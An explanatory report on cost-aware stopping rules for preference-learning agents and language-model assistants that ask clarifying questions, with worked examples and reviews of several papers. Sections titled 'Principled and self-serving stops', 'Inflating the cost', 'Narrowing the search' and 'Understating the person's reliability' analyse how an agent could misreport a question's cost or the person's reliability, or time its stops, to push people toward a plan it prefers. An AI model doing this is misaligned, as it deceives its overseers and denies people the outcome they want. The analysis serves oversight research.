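# When a preference-learning agent stops asking: cost-aware stopping rules and how they can be gamed

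## What it means to stop asking about a person's preferences

Active preference learning methods let a computer system learn what a person wants by choosing which questions to ask them. A typical question, or preference query, offers two options and asks which one the person prefers. Researchers usually call the system an agent because it acts on the answers. It chooses each question based on the answers so far instead of following a fixed list. Every question takes some of the person's time and attention, so at some point the agent has to stop asking and act.

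The agent begins with several hypotheses about what the person wants and a probability for each, called the prior. It also uses a choice model, which is the assumed probability of each answer under each hypothesis. People misread questions or answer in a hurry, so most choice models allow for wrong answers. When an answer arrives, the agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis. The results, rescaled to add up to one, are the posterior. When the questions end, the agent normally chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the option's worth to the person averaged over the posterior.

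*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes how robots usually learn people's preferences. A robot shows someone two possible movements and asks which is better. It selects the query that should reduce its uncertainty the most, using the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that people pick the better option more reliably the further apart the two are in value. That assumption can be wrong. The standard model doesn't account for what the person was paying attention to, so *Asking Smarter Questions* adds a separate weight for how much each feature of a movement influences the answer.

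### A careful plan and a quick plan

Suppose an assistant must carry out a task using either a careful plan (A) or a quick plan (B). The person wants one of them, and the assistant initially gives each a probability of 0.5. The wanted plan is worth 1 to the person and the other is worth 0. The assistant can ask which plan the person wants as often as it likes. Each answer is right with probability 0.8, and each question subtracts c from the value the person receives.

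An answer in favour of A is four times as likely if the person wants A as if they want B (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds on A by four. An answer in favour of B divides those odds by four. Opposite answers cancel, so the posterior depends only on the lead, which is the number of answers for one plan minus the number for the other. With a lead of k answers, the posterior for the leading plan is 4^k/(1+4^k), or 0.80 for a lead of one, 0.941 for two and 0.985 for three.

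The formula assumes that the errors are independent. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) makes the same assumption for preference learning in general, treating a person's answers as independent of one another given what the person wants. This is a strong assumption, and it fails if the assistant repeats a question word for word and the person simply repeats their first answer. The correct posterior would then stay at 0.80 no matter how many matching answers the person gave. The example therefore works best if the questions approach the choice from different sides.

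### Three families of stopping rule

One family of rules weighs a question's value against its cost. The value of information is how much asking the question is expected to improve the final decision. Before any answer, the assistant can only make a guess worth 0.5. After one answer it will be right with probability 0.8, so the first question has a value of 0.3 and is worth asking if its cost, c, is below that. These rules need the most inputs: the posterior, the choice model, the worth of each outcome and the cost of a question. Benefit and cost must also be in the same unit. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) illustrates this with legal search, where reading a document might cost £5 of an analyst's time and finding a relevant one might save £200 in litigation.

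The same work gives a simple test for when stopping is certainly right, which is when even perfect information would not be worth the price of the next question. At a lead of two, perfect information would raise the assistant's chance of being right from 0.941 to 1, a gain of 0.059. If a question costs more than that, no further calculation is necessary. (Some rules in this family count expected information gain, the expected fall in the posterior's entropy, in place of the improvement in the decision, as *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) does with simulated users.)

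A query budget requires much less. Someone sets a limit in advance on the number or total cost of questions, and the agent stops when it reaches that limit. *Query-Based Committee Selection* (2026) uses this set-up for elections in which asking voters for full rankings would be too much work. A cost function determines how much of the budget each query uses. The agent needs only a running total and the cost function, but the paper notes that the choice of cost function can greatly influence which way of asking looks efficient.

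With a posterior cutoff, the agent stops once it is sure enough, for example when one plan has a probability of 95 percent. This decision depends on the posterior and its inputs, especially the choice model. The rule accounts for the cost of a question only if the designer considered it when setting the cutoff. With only a cutoff, the agent can keep asking for a long time when answers conflict, so designers often add a cap on the number of questions. The protocol in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) ends when a posterior measure of remaining doubt falls to 0.10 or after a set number of additional comparisons, whichever comes first.

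Stopping on the evidence instead of at a fixed count makes the assistant more accurate without asking more questions on average. With exactly three questions, it picks the right plan with probability 0.896. If it stops at a lead of two, it asks 2.94 questions on average and is right with probability 0.941. The fixed count can waste a question, because when the first two answers agree, the third cannot change the decision. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (Li and Liu, 2026) works through a similar example in which each answer is right with probability 0.75. Fixing the number of answers at twenty leaves an error rate of 0.9 percent. Stopping at a lead of about ten, which also takes twenty answers on average, cuts the error rate to 0.0017 percent.

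Those figures come from a setting where the choice model is exactly right and there are only two possibilities. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* tested more alternatives and found a much smaller gain. Against a fixed budget of at least the same average cost, the adaptive protocol found the best alternative significantly more often in only 3 of 12 comparisons, though the fixed budget won none.

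### Stopping as a recursion

The three families are all partial answers to one problem, which has an exact statement. Write p for the current posterior, D(p) for the value of deciding now, and p′ for the posterior after the next answer. The best achievable value V(p) satisfies

V(p) = max{ D(p), E[V(p′)] − c }

In words, the agent at each posterior compares the value of deciding now with the expected value of asking one more question, minus that question's cost, and takes the larger. V appears on both sides because the next answer may lead to another question. If the agent can choose among several questions, the second term uses the best one. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) sets up preference elicitation this way, with a discount on later rewards. The formula leaves out the cost of questions already asked. *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling*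 (Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn, 2018) points out that in the similar problem of buying labels for training data, only the cost of further samples should matter.

With a question cost of 0.05 and a lead of one for plan A, deciding now is worth 0.80. If the assistant asks again, the next answer favours A with probability 0.68, which raises the lead to two and makes deciding worth 0.941. With probability 0.32 the answer favours B and returns the assistant to even odds, a position worth 0.794 if it continues optimally. The weighted average is 0.894, and subtracting the cost leaves 0.844, so asking is better than deciding now. At a lead of two, the same calculation gives 0.902 for asking and 0.941 for deciding, so the assistant should stop.

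The best rule in this example is always to stop at some fixed lead. The table gives the net value to the person for three costs. Net value is the probability of a right choice minus the average cost of the questions.

| Stop at a lead of | Posterior | Average number of questions | Net value, c = 0.10 | Net value, c = 0.05 | Net value, c = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never ask) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
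| 1 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.780 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 2.94 | 0.647 | 0.794 | 0.882 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 4.85 | 0.500 | 0.742 | 0.888 |

A lead of one is right when a question costs between about 0.073 and 0.3, a lead of two between 0.023 and 0.073, and a lead of three between 0.0065 and 0.023. A posterior cutoff therefore implies a cost for the person's time. A cutoff of 95 percent requires a lead of three, which is right only in the last of these ranges. If a question costs 0.05, the person would be better off with an assistant that asked one question and acted on the answer (0.750) than with one that insisted on 95 percent (0.742). A budget also implies a cost per question. Li and Liu show that setting a cost per observation and setting a budget for the expected number of observations are two descriptions of the same problem. The best value at a given cost per observation comes from choosing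 the best average budget and subtracting the cost of the observations.

The problem of when to stop asking predates computers that ask questions. Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* that the US Navy wanted to know, during the Second World War, which of two projectile designs was better. The standard advice was to choose the number of test firings in advance, perhaps 1,000. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer would often see the answer well before the end. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, then government statisticians, could not solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald. Wald's method, which he published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), checks after every observation whether to accept a hypothesis, reject it or continue. In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949)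 treated the general case of choosing among several actions when both mistakes and observations are costly, and gave explicit solutions for two actions and a constant cost per observation.

### Why most agents look only one question ahead

With two plans, the state of the problem is a single number, the lead, and the recursion is easy to solve. Real preferences cover many features, so the posterior is a distribution over a space with many dimensions. Boutilier notes that V then has no convenient closed form, so one has to approximate it. Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn limit how many samples ahead their method looks, and find that any limit above one takes considerable computation because the method must track how beliefs could develop at every step. Even looking one step ahead can be slow. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) summarises experiments in which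 an exact calculation of the most valuable next question took two weeks for a dataset of 506 options, while a shortcut took 0.05 seconds.

So most practical systems use a one-step rule: they stop when the next single question is not worth its cost, and ignore what later questions could add. In the example, this rule can stop too early. When plan A leads by one, another answer for A confirms the choice, and an answer for B only brings the odds back to even. Neither answer can make B the better choice, so the next question has zero value by itself and the one-step rule stops at any positive cost. If a question cost 0.001, the best rule would continue to a lead of five and earn the person 0.991, against 0.799 for the one-step rule.

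Boutilier warns of this failure, in which a system that looks one step ahead never tries to reduce its uncertainty because no single question can change the decision. Looking two steps ahead recovers much of the loss here. From a lead of one, the assistant could ask once more, stop if the answer agrees, and ask a second time if it does not. That adds 0.096 to the chance of a right choice and takes 1.32 questions on average, so it is worthwhile whenever c is below about 0.073. In general, though, the loss from a one-step rule is not guaranteed to be small. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, note that in a related problem, where an agent pays to open boxes and finally keeps the content of one, the gap between looking one step ahead and the best policy can be arbitrarily large.

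### Principled and self-serving stops

A stop is principled if it follows from the person's interests, the true cost of a question and the evidence, and self-serving if the agent times it, or justifies it with distorted inputs, to favour an outcome the agent prefers. The number of questions asked is not enough to tell which kind of stop occurred. Stopping after one answer is the best policy when a question costs 0.10 but a poor one when it costs 0.05. A poor stop is also not always self-serving. An assistant with a one-step rule stops too early at a cost of 0.05, which leaves the person worse off, but it does so equally for the careful plan and the quick one and so doesn't push the person towards either.

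Now suppose the assistant prefers the quick plan, perhaps because it is less work. It could use two powers, and it could have either one without the other.

The first is the power to report the rule's inputs. Boutilier counts mental burden, computation and response time as parts of a question's cost. An outsider can hardly measure mental burden, and in practice the figure may well come from the assistant itself. Suppose the true cost is 0.05, the first answer favours the quick plan, and the assistant reports a cost of 0.10. The best rule for the reported cost stops the questioning at once, but at the true cost another question was worth asking, so the person loses 0.044 in expected value. The assistant can also get past a posterior cutoff by misreporting the choice model. If it claims that answers are right with probability 0.9, two matching answers appear to give a posterior of 0.988, which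 passes a 95 percent cutoff even though the correct posterior is 0.941.

The second power is to choose when to stop. The assistant can use it while reporting only true numbers, by acting as soon as the answers lean towards the quick plan and asking again when they lean towards the careful one. The answers in hand mean the same thing whatever the reason for stopping, as Parmigiani (2012) notes in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, but the timing still affects how often each plan is chosen. An overseer, meaning whoever checks the agent's questioning and can impose rules on it, could remove this power by making the stopping rule binding, but the agent would still control the rule's inputs. If the overseer audits the inputs but doesn't make the rule binding, the agent can still choose when to stop. A query budget prevents this only if the agent must use all of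 it, since a maximum still allows an early stop.

Another possibility is to let the person decide when to stop. Viappiani and Boutilier study systems that show a set of options, which the person can treat either as recommendations or as a question about their taste. They prove that, if people answer without error, the best set to recommend is also the most informative set to ask about, looking one question ahead. The system then needs no separate questioning phase, and the person can stop at any time. But the system still supplies the model of the person and the options on the screen, so it may control the information the person uses to decide when to stop.

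## A robot that stops when a question costs more than it tells

A one-step rule is easiest to state when information and cost are both measured in bits. The robot estimates how much it would learn about the person from the best available question, subtracts the question's cost, and stops if the result is negative. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gave an early statement of this rule for robots that learn from preference queries, and proved that it finds the best time to stop among plans that fix the number of questions in advance. The proof doesn't cover plans that continue only after certain answers, so a robot can follow the rule without gaming it and still stop too early.

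### The reward and the choice model

Bıyık and colleagues assume that the worth of a movement, or trajectory, is a weighted sum of a few measured features:

R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, Φ(ξ) is the list of its features, and ω is the list of weights the person attaches to them. In the driving simulator, the features describe the car's speed, its heading, its distance from another car and how well it keeps to its lane. The designer supplies the features, and the robot learns only the weights.

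The choice model is the Bradley-Terry model from the previous section. With two trajectories, it gives option 1 the probability

P(1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the two trajectories have the same reward, the person picks each of them half the time. If their rewards differ by 1.39, the person picks the better one four times as often as the other, or 80 percent of the time, as in the example of the careful and the quick plan. An appendix adds a multiplier, β, on all the rewards. When β is low, the person's answers are noisy, and when it is high, the person nearly always picks the better option.

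### Two kinds of uncertainty

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit, an 80/20 choice has 0.722, and a certain answer has zero. Expected information gain, the expected fall in the posterior's entropy, is hard to picture when ω has many dimensions, but Bıyık and colleagues rewrite it in terms of the answer:

gain(Q) = H(answer | Q) − E_ω[ H(answer | Q, ω) ]

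H stands for entropy, and E_ω for an average over the posterior. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew the person's weights, which comes from the person's own difficulty in answering. So a good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently.

Suppose a household robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. It could ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The robot can't predict the answer, so the first term is close to 1 bit. But the person can barely tell the two speeds apart, so the second term is also close to 1 bit, and the robot learns almost nothing from the answer. If each possible person would answer with certainty, and half of them would pick each option,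 the gain would be 1 bit, which is the most a question with two options can yield.

An older method, volume removal, selects questions only by how unpredictable their answers are to the robot. Bıyık and colleagues prove that under this method, a question comparing two identical trajectories scores as high as any other. They also tested volume removal against information gain with 15 people using simulators and 12 using a physical robot. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier.

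### The stopping theorem

To decide when to stop, the robot gives each query a cost, c(Q), and looks for the query with the highest net value:

r* = max over Q of [ gain(Q) − c(Q) ]

Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the cost could reflect how long an answer takes, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. The cost has to be in bits, so someone must decide, for example, how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth. According to their Theorem 3, the robot should stop if and only if r* is negative.

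The proof starts with a plan to ask a fixed number of further questions, say three, when r* is negative, meaning that no question is worth its cost now. The total information from the three answers is the gain from the first, plus the gain from the second given the first answer, plus the gain from the third given the first two. Answers partly repeat one another, so on average a later question gains no more than it would if the robot asked it now. (Mathematicians call this diminishing-returns property submodularity.) Each question therefore has an average net value of at most r*, so the whole plan is worth at most 3r*, which is negative.

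The diminishing returns depend on the answers being independent of one another given the person's weights. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that information gain has diminishing returns under this kind of conditional independence, though not in general. For the other half of the theorem, if r* is zero or more, asking that question and then stopping is at least as good in expectation as stopping now.

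Counting bits avoids one weakness of the one-step rule. At a lead of one, the next question has no value for the decision by itself but still gains 0.182 bits, so a robot that counts bits will ask it if the cost is lower than that. But the robot may also ask questions that give it information without changing what it does. Measuring the benefit in the person's utility would avoid this, but *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) shows that diminishing returns are then no longer guaranteed, even when answers are independent.

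### The stopping experiment

Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule in four simulated environments: an abstract linear system, the driving simulator, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches for a goal among obstacles. Simulated people answered the questions according to the choice model. In each environment, the robot searched a fixed set of 500,000 randomly generated questions.

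The cost was meant to favour questions that are easy to interpret, because the two trajectories differ mainly in one feature:

c(Q) = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference)

Two drives that differ by 2.0 in speed and by at most 0.5 in everything else would cost ε − 1.5. The discount for clarity can exceed the single bit that a two-option question can yield at most. If ε is too small, some queries have a negative cost, and the robot will never stop because there is always a question that seems to pay for itself. (An extended journal version of the work requires costs to be positive, which this formula guarantees only if ε is large enough.)

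The researchers chose ε by simulation. For each of 100 simulated people, they found the first point at which the learned weights had stopped improving, meaning their alignment with the true weights had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three queries in a row. They recorded the ε that would have made the best net value zero at that point, averaged the 100 values, and tested the average on 100 other simulated people. The rule stopped with near-optimal cumulative reward (total information gain minus total cost) in all four environments. A constant cost of ε per question gave similar results.

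This is good evidence that the rule does well by its own measure when the choice model is correct, but weaker evidence that it serves people. The study set the cost that determined when to stop from the point where learning levelled off, rather than from anyone's time or effort. Finding that point requires the true weights, which are known only in a simulation. The human participants always answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, so the study never tested the stopping rule on them. The study also compared the rule's reward with the average reward over the course of the questioning, which doesn't show how far the rule falls short of the best plan that adapts to the answers.

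### What a surprising answer is worth

The proof has a gap because its bound holds only on average over the answers that might come first. A question asked later yields no more information on average than it would now, but it can yield much more after a particular answer. The following counterexample is original to this report and does not come from Bıyık and colleagues.

Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.95 that the person wants plan A. Answers are right 80 percent of the time, and each question costs 0.07 bits. The first question would gain 0.056 bits, which is less than its cost, so the assistant stops under the rule. But there is a 0.23 probability that the answer would favour B. That answer would lower the probability of A to 0.826, and a second question would then gain 0.165 bits, more than twice its cost. If the first answer favoured A instead, the second question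 would gain only 0.015 bits. The average gain from the second question is therefore 0.050 bits, slightly less than from the first, which is consistent with the proof.

Instead of always averaging several answers, the assistant can ask one question and then ask a second only if the first answer is surprising.

| Plan | Expected gain (bits) | Average number of questions | Net value at 0.07 per question |
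|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask once | 0.056 | 1 | −0.014 |
| Ask twice, whatever the first answer | 0.106 | 2 | −0.034 |
| Ask again only after a surprising answer | 0.094 | 1.23 | +0.008 |
| Best adaptive plan | 0.185 | 1.87 | +0.054 |

The proof correctly rules out plans that ask exactly once or exactly twice, which are worse than stopping. The two adaptive plans are better than stopping, so the theorem is false as a claim about all plans. Asking again only after a surprise is better than stopping whenever a question costs between 0.056 and 0.076 bits, but a robot that follows the rule asks nothing in that range.

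The two-question plan gains information but can't change the decision, because A still has a probability of 0.543 after two answers in favour of B. The best adaptive plan keeps asking until the probability of A reaches 0.987 or the probability of B reaches 0.982, which raises the chance of a right choice from 0.95 to 0.987. Nearly all the benefit goes to the one person in twenty who wants B. The stopping rule never asks that person a question and always gives them A, whereas the best adaptive plan gives them B about three times in four.

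The rule's only possible error is to stop the robot too early. The second half of the theorem is sound, so the robot never asks a question when stopping would have been better, as measured in bits.

### Later work on the rule

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) builds the stopping rule into a larger algorithm called DemPref. The person first demonstrates the task, which gives the robot a prior over the weights. The robot then asks preference queries until even the best query has negative net value. The 2019 paper claimed that choosing one question at a time is close to optimal because information gain is submodular. The 2020 version withdraws that guarantee because information gain is not *adaptive* submodular. Adaptive submodularity would require returns to diminish after every possible sequence of answers, and the surprising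 answer above violates it. The 2020 version keeps the stopping theorem, with essentially the same proof.

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) gives the same reason for caution about choosing queries one at a time. A greedy choice is within a constant factor of the best when the robot picks all its queries before seeing any answers, but that guarantee no longer holds once each query can depend on earlier answers. Bıyık's 2022 thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, extends the use of mutual information to rewards that are not a weighted sum of features. Mutual information has therefore been used in more settings than the stopping theorem, and the known problem with adaptive questioning applies to both.

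DemPref also shows how a robot can have a confident prior before it asks anything. In the Fetch simulation, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are hard to give on that task, so more of them can concentrate the prior further from the truth. They studied how fast the robot learned, not when it stopped, but a prior like this would also lower the expected gain of every question, so the robot could stop asking because it was confident in a wrong estimate.

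Experiments can partly show how much is lost by stopping early. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026) analyses the same gain-minus-cost rule for choosing which measurements to take before making a prediction, such as which medical tests to order. Among small problems with unequal costs that could be solved exactly, the one-step rule matched the best achievable value in 97 percent of cases and came close in the rest. The shortfall could not be computed on a large clinical dataset. These results suggest that serious losses are uncommon in problems like those tested, but they don't bound the loss for a robot learning someone's preferences.

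Bingham traces the rule's failures to measurements that are informative only in combination. If the robot needs to know whether two coins landed the same way up, it learns nothing from looking at either coin alone, so a one-step rule makes it stop at any positive cost. But the rule also fails in the example with the 0.95 prior, where each answer is informative by itself and the answers are independent given what the person wants.

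The exact remedy is the recursion from the previous section, with information as the benefit. Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, prove that it gives the best stopping rule for any fixed way of choosing experiments. They then train a system to learn both how to choose experiments and when to stop, and find that straightforward training can get stuck on stopping too early. A system that chooses poor experiments gains little by continuing, so it stops, and then has few chances to learn to choose better ones. They address this by forcing the system to continue at first and gradually phasing in the option to stop. An overseer who sees a trained agent stop too early therefore can't conclude that it prefers the outcome of stopping early.

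### Inflating the cost

An agent that does prefer an outcome can get it by changing the rule's inputs. The next table, also an original calculation, is for the assistant that starts with even odds. It shows the gain from the next question at each lead, first with the true reliability of 80 percent and then with an assumed reliability of 60 percent.

| Current lead | Gain at 80% reliability (bits) | Gain at an assumed 60% (bits) |
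|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.278 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

Suppose the true cost of a question is 0.06 bits. An honest assistant asks until one plan leads by three and picks the right plan 98.5 percent of the time. If it reports a cost of 0.07, it stops at a lead of two and is right 94.1 percent of the time. If it reports 0.20, it stops after one answer, and if it reports 0.30, it never asks. When the odds start even and it never asks, it has no evidence for either plan and can pick the one it prefers.

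A cost that is too high from the start affects both plans equally unless the prior already favours one of them. The assistant can bias the result more by changing the cost partway through. Suppose it prefers the quick plan and reports the true cost of 0.06 until that plan takes the lead, then raises the reported cost to 0.20. A person who wants the careful plan would then get the quick one about 25 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent under the honest rule. Every answer is genuine, and the assistant applies the stopping rule correctly to the cost it reports.

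If costs differ between questions, an agent can influence what it learns without changing anything midway. A robot that prefers to move fast could claim that questions about speed are hard to interpret and assign each one a cost of more than 1 bit. Since the answer to a two-option question can't provide more than 1 bit of information, the robot would never ask about speed. It could still ask many reasonable questions about everything else and then stop according to the rule.

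The robot also controls part of the true cost. In a study of DemPref that used the older volume-removal method, the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each query, and several participants complained about the wait. Slowness raises the cost of each question, so a robot could report that cost accurately and still have created its own reason to stop.

### Narrowing the search

The theorem requires the robot to use the best of all possible queries. Searching fewer queries can lower r* but never raise it, so a robot can make itself stop by leaving good questions out of the search. If the only question left compares two nearly identical trajectories, and the person would answer it correctly 55 percent of the time, a robot starting from even odds would gain 0.007 bits by asking it. At a cost of 0.07 bits the robot stops, although a clearer question would have gained 0.278 bits.

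Leaving out a whole topic has the same effect as penalizing its questions so heavily that the robot never asks them. If the search includes no queries that vary the speed, the robot eventually learns the other weights well enough for r* to turn negative, and it stops. Its uncertainty about speed stays where the prior or earlier evidence left it, and it keeps the default speed. However, a restricted search is not by itself a sign of a self-serving stop. Bıyık and colleagues restricted theirs to 500,000 random queries to save computing time.

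### Understating the person's reliability

The assumed reliability of answers affects the gain through the second term of the two-entropy formula, the person's own uncertainty. If the assistant claims that answers are right 60 percent of the time instead of 80, the gain of the first question falls from 0.278 to 0.029 bits. In the robot's choice model, multiplying β by about 0.29 is enough to make this change. At a cost of 0.07 bits per question, the assistant would then ask nothing, whereas the honest rule would have it keep asking until one plan led by two answers. Its chance of picking the right plan would fall from 94.1 percent to 50 percent.

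The false figure also weakens any answers the assistant does collect. Two matching answers would raise the probability of the leading plan only to 0.692 instead of 0.941, so an initial bias towards the agent's favourite would survive more evidence against it. (Overstating reliability has the opposite effect and is more useful against a posterior cutoff.)

Understating reliability can also lengthen the questioning. At a lead of three, the false gain in the table is slightly higher than the true one because the assistant is still uncertain. If a question cost 0.01 bits, an honest assistant would stop at a lead of four, and one that assumed 60 percent reliability would continue to a lead of six. An agent could use the same false figure to avoid asking when the cost per question is high and to prolong the questioning when it is low.

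A wrong figure can also be an honest mistake. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is limited by how accurately it models the person. Their appendix shows how a robot could learn the settings of the choice model from the person's answers instead of assuming them. They tested this in simulations with one setting, how different two options must be before a person notices, and the robot still learned well without knowing it in advance. But a robot that assumes the person's answers have a low enough reliability never asks a question, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the assumption.

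## Language-model assistants that weigh a question against the user's effort

A robot that measures information in bits may ask questions whose answers wouldn't change what it does. Language-model assistants are especially prone to this problem because ordinary requests leave so much unsaid. A request for a flight to London leaves open the budget, the departure time and the number of stops, and only some of these details affect which flight is best. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the assistant ask only when the expected improvement in its final choice outweighs the user's effort in answering. The language model estimates most of the quantities in that comparison, so errors in its estimates change when it stops asking.

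### How the rule works

The assistant begins with a set of possible user intents, such as the diseases a patient might have, and a set of final actions. Each turn has five steps:

1. The language model gives each intent a probability, based on the conversation so far.
2. The assistant works out the expected utility of every action. The highest is V(b), the value of acting now, where b stands for the probabilities.
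3. The model proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no.
4. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each intent would answer. Averaging over the intents gives P(y), the probability of each answer y.
5. The assistant adds each imagined answer to the conversation, and the model produces new probabilities, b_y.

The value of information of a question q is then

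VoI(q) = Σ P(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The assistant subtracts the cost of a question, c, and asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive. Otherwise it acts. This is a one-step rule, since it values each question as if it were the last.

The fifth step replaces Bayes' rule with a fresh estimate from the model. Under Bayes' rule, the new probabilities, averaged over the possible answers, always equal the current ones. Separate prompts don't guarantee this, so the calculation can show value where there is none. In the example of the assistant choosing between the careful plan (A) and the quick plan (B), one answer in favour of A has given A a probability of 0.80. A second answer for A should raise that to 0.941, and with that figure the second question is worth exactly zero. If the model estimates 0.97 instead, the question appears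 to be worth 0.020. If it estimates 0.90, the question appears to be worth −0.028, which is impossible for real information because the assistant could always ignore the answer.

### Results in four tasks

Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In a game of 20 Questions, the model had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess was worth 1 point. In a medical version, it had to identify one of 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10 points. In the third task, the model saw five of a user's earlier flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. The fourth was an online shopping task in which the researchers had removed details such as size and colour from the requests.

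The four alternatives were never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needs to, and stopping once the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. The last is a posterior cutoff that uses the model's own confidence estimate. The main experiments used costs of 0.01 and 0.05 per question. The table shows a wider range of costs for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two guessing games combined. The scores work out as the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20.

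| Cost per question | Best alternative | Score of best alternative | Score of value-of-information rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Stop at 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | Stop at 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | Stop at 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The paper's headline result, a gain of up to 1.36 points "in high-cost settings", comes from the middle of this range. At the two highest costs, the rule did worse than the best alternative. Another table lists scores of 4.05 for the rule and 3.79 for the best alternative at a cost of 0.05, which would make the gain 0.26. Dong and colleagues report that the rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but their tables show five conditions in which an alternative scored higher.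 The gap was small in three of those. For example, with GPT-4.1 at a cost of 0.01, the rule scored 14.14 on the guessing games and a fixed limit of 20 questions scored 14.40.

The rule's practical advantage is that it needs no tuning. The best alternative in the table changes with the cost, so a designer would have to find it by trial and error. On flights, GPT-4.1 scored 0.35 with the rule after an average of 1.5 questions, compared with 0.32 for the best fixed number of questions. In the shop, the rule roughly tied with the alternatives.

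Unless the negative score at a cost of 0.20 was bad luck, the model must have overestimated what its questions were worth. With correct inputs, a one-step rule can't do worse on average than acting immediately, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. The medical prompt may be one reason for the overestimate, since it had the model say how a patient with each disease would answer, yes or no, without allowing for unusual cases. In the example of the two plans, treating answers that are right 80 percent of the time as certain would raise the apparent value of the first question from 0.3 to 0.5.

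One pair of dialogues, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, shows how the stakes affect stopping. In the animal game, the value-of-information rule stopped after eight questions with the correct guess, an alpaca, at a stated confidence of 55 percent. A rule that stops at 90 percent confidence would have taken 17 questions to reach the same guess. In the medical game, the model's confidence in irritable bowel syndrome was 90 percent after nine questions, so the threshold rule would have stopped with the wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information rule continued because the next question's estimated value was still 0.70 points, and it reached the correct diagnosis, constipation.

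### Why value differs from information gain

The measures differ as soon as one of the two plans leads. The next answer still provides information, but it has no value for the decision because it can't make the other plan the better choice.

| Current lead | Information gain of next question (bits) | Value of next question | Value if the right plan is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.278 | 0.3 | 3 |
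| 1 | 0.182 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0 | 0 |

The one-step rule therefore stops after one answer, although continuing to a lead of two would give a better expected result whenever a question costs less than about 0.073. Higher stakes make this failure worse. If the right plan is worth 10, as a correct diagnosis was in the experiment, and a question costs 0.05, the one-step rule still stops after one answer, because the calculated value of a second question is zero whatever the stakes. Its expected result is 7.95, while the best rule would continue to a lead of four, for an expected result of 9.63.

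Information gain has the opposite weakness. Suppose the assistant could also ask whether the person prefers a blue or a green calendar, and the person would answer with certainty. An assistant that maximised information gain would ask this question first because it yields a full bit, more than three times as much as the question about the plans, even though the answer is worth nothing if neither plan involves a calendar.

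As with the worthless second question, real preferences can make a question useful only if others follow it. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi to simulate an assistant that asked whether a person had ranked certain kinds in their top two and guessed the rest. Each question subtracted 0.3 from welfare, where a correct guess was worth 1. Average welfare began to rise only with the third question and was highest at four, so a rule that looks only one question ahead would have asked nothing.

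Park and colleagues also find that a rule that maximises average welfare can leave minorities badly served. When one group of users is small enough, the burden of extra questions on all users outweighs the benefit to that group, so the assistant gives the group what the majority wants. As the researchers gave more weight to the worst-off users, the best number of sushi questions rose from four to nine and then to all ten. An assistant that stops asking to maximise average benefit can therefore still consistently favour one outcome.

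The zero-value problem is probably milder early in a game with 100 animals, when one answer can easily change the best guess. It matters more near the end, when one animal is the favourite and no single answer can change that.

### When the user can correct the assistant

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) extended the approach to open-ended requests. In its method, REVOIR, the language model proposes several possible intents in words instead of choosing from a fixed list. It then scores how well each intent fits the conversation and estimates how well a possible response would satisfy each one. REVOIR asks a question only if asking has a better expected result, after costs, than acting.

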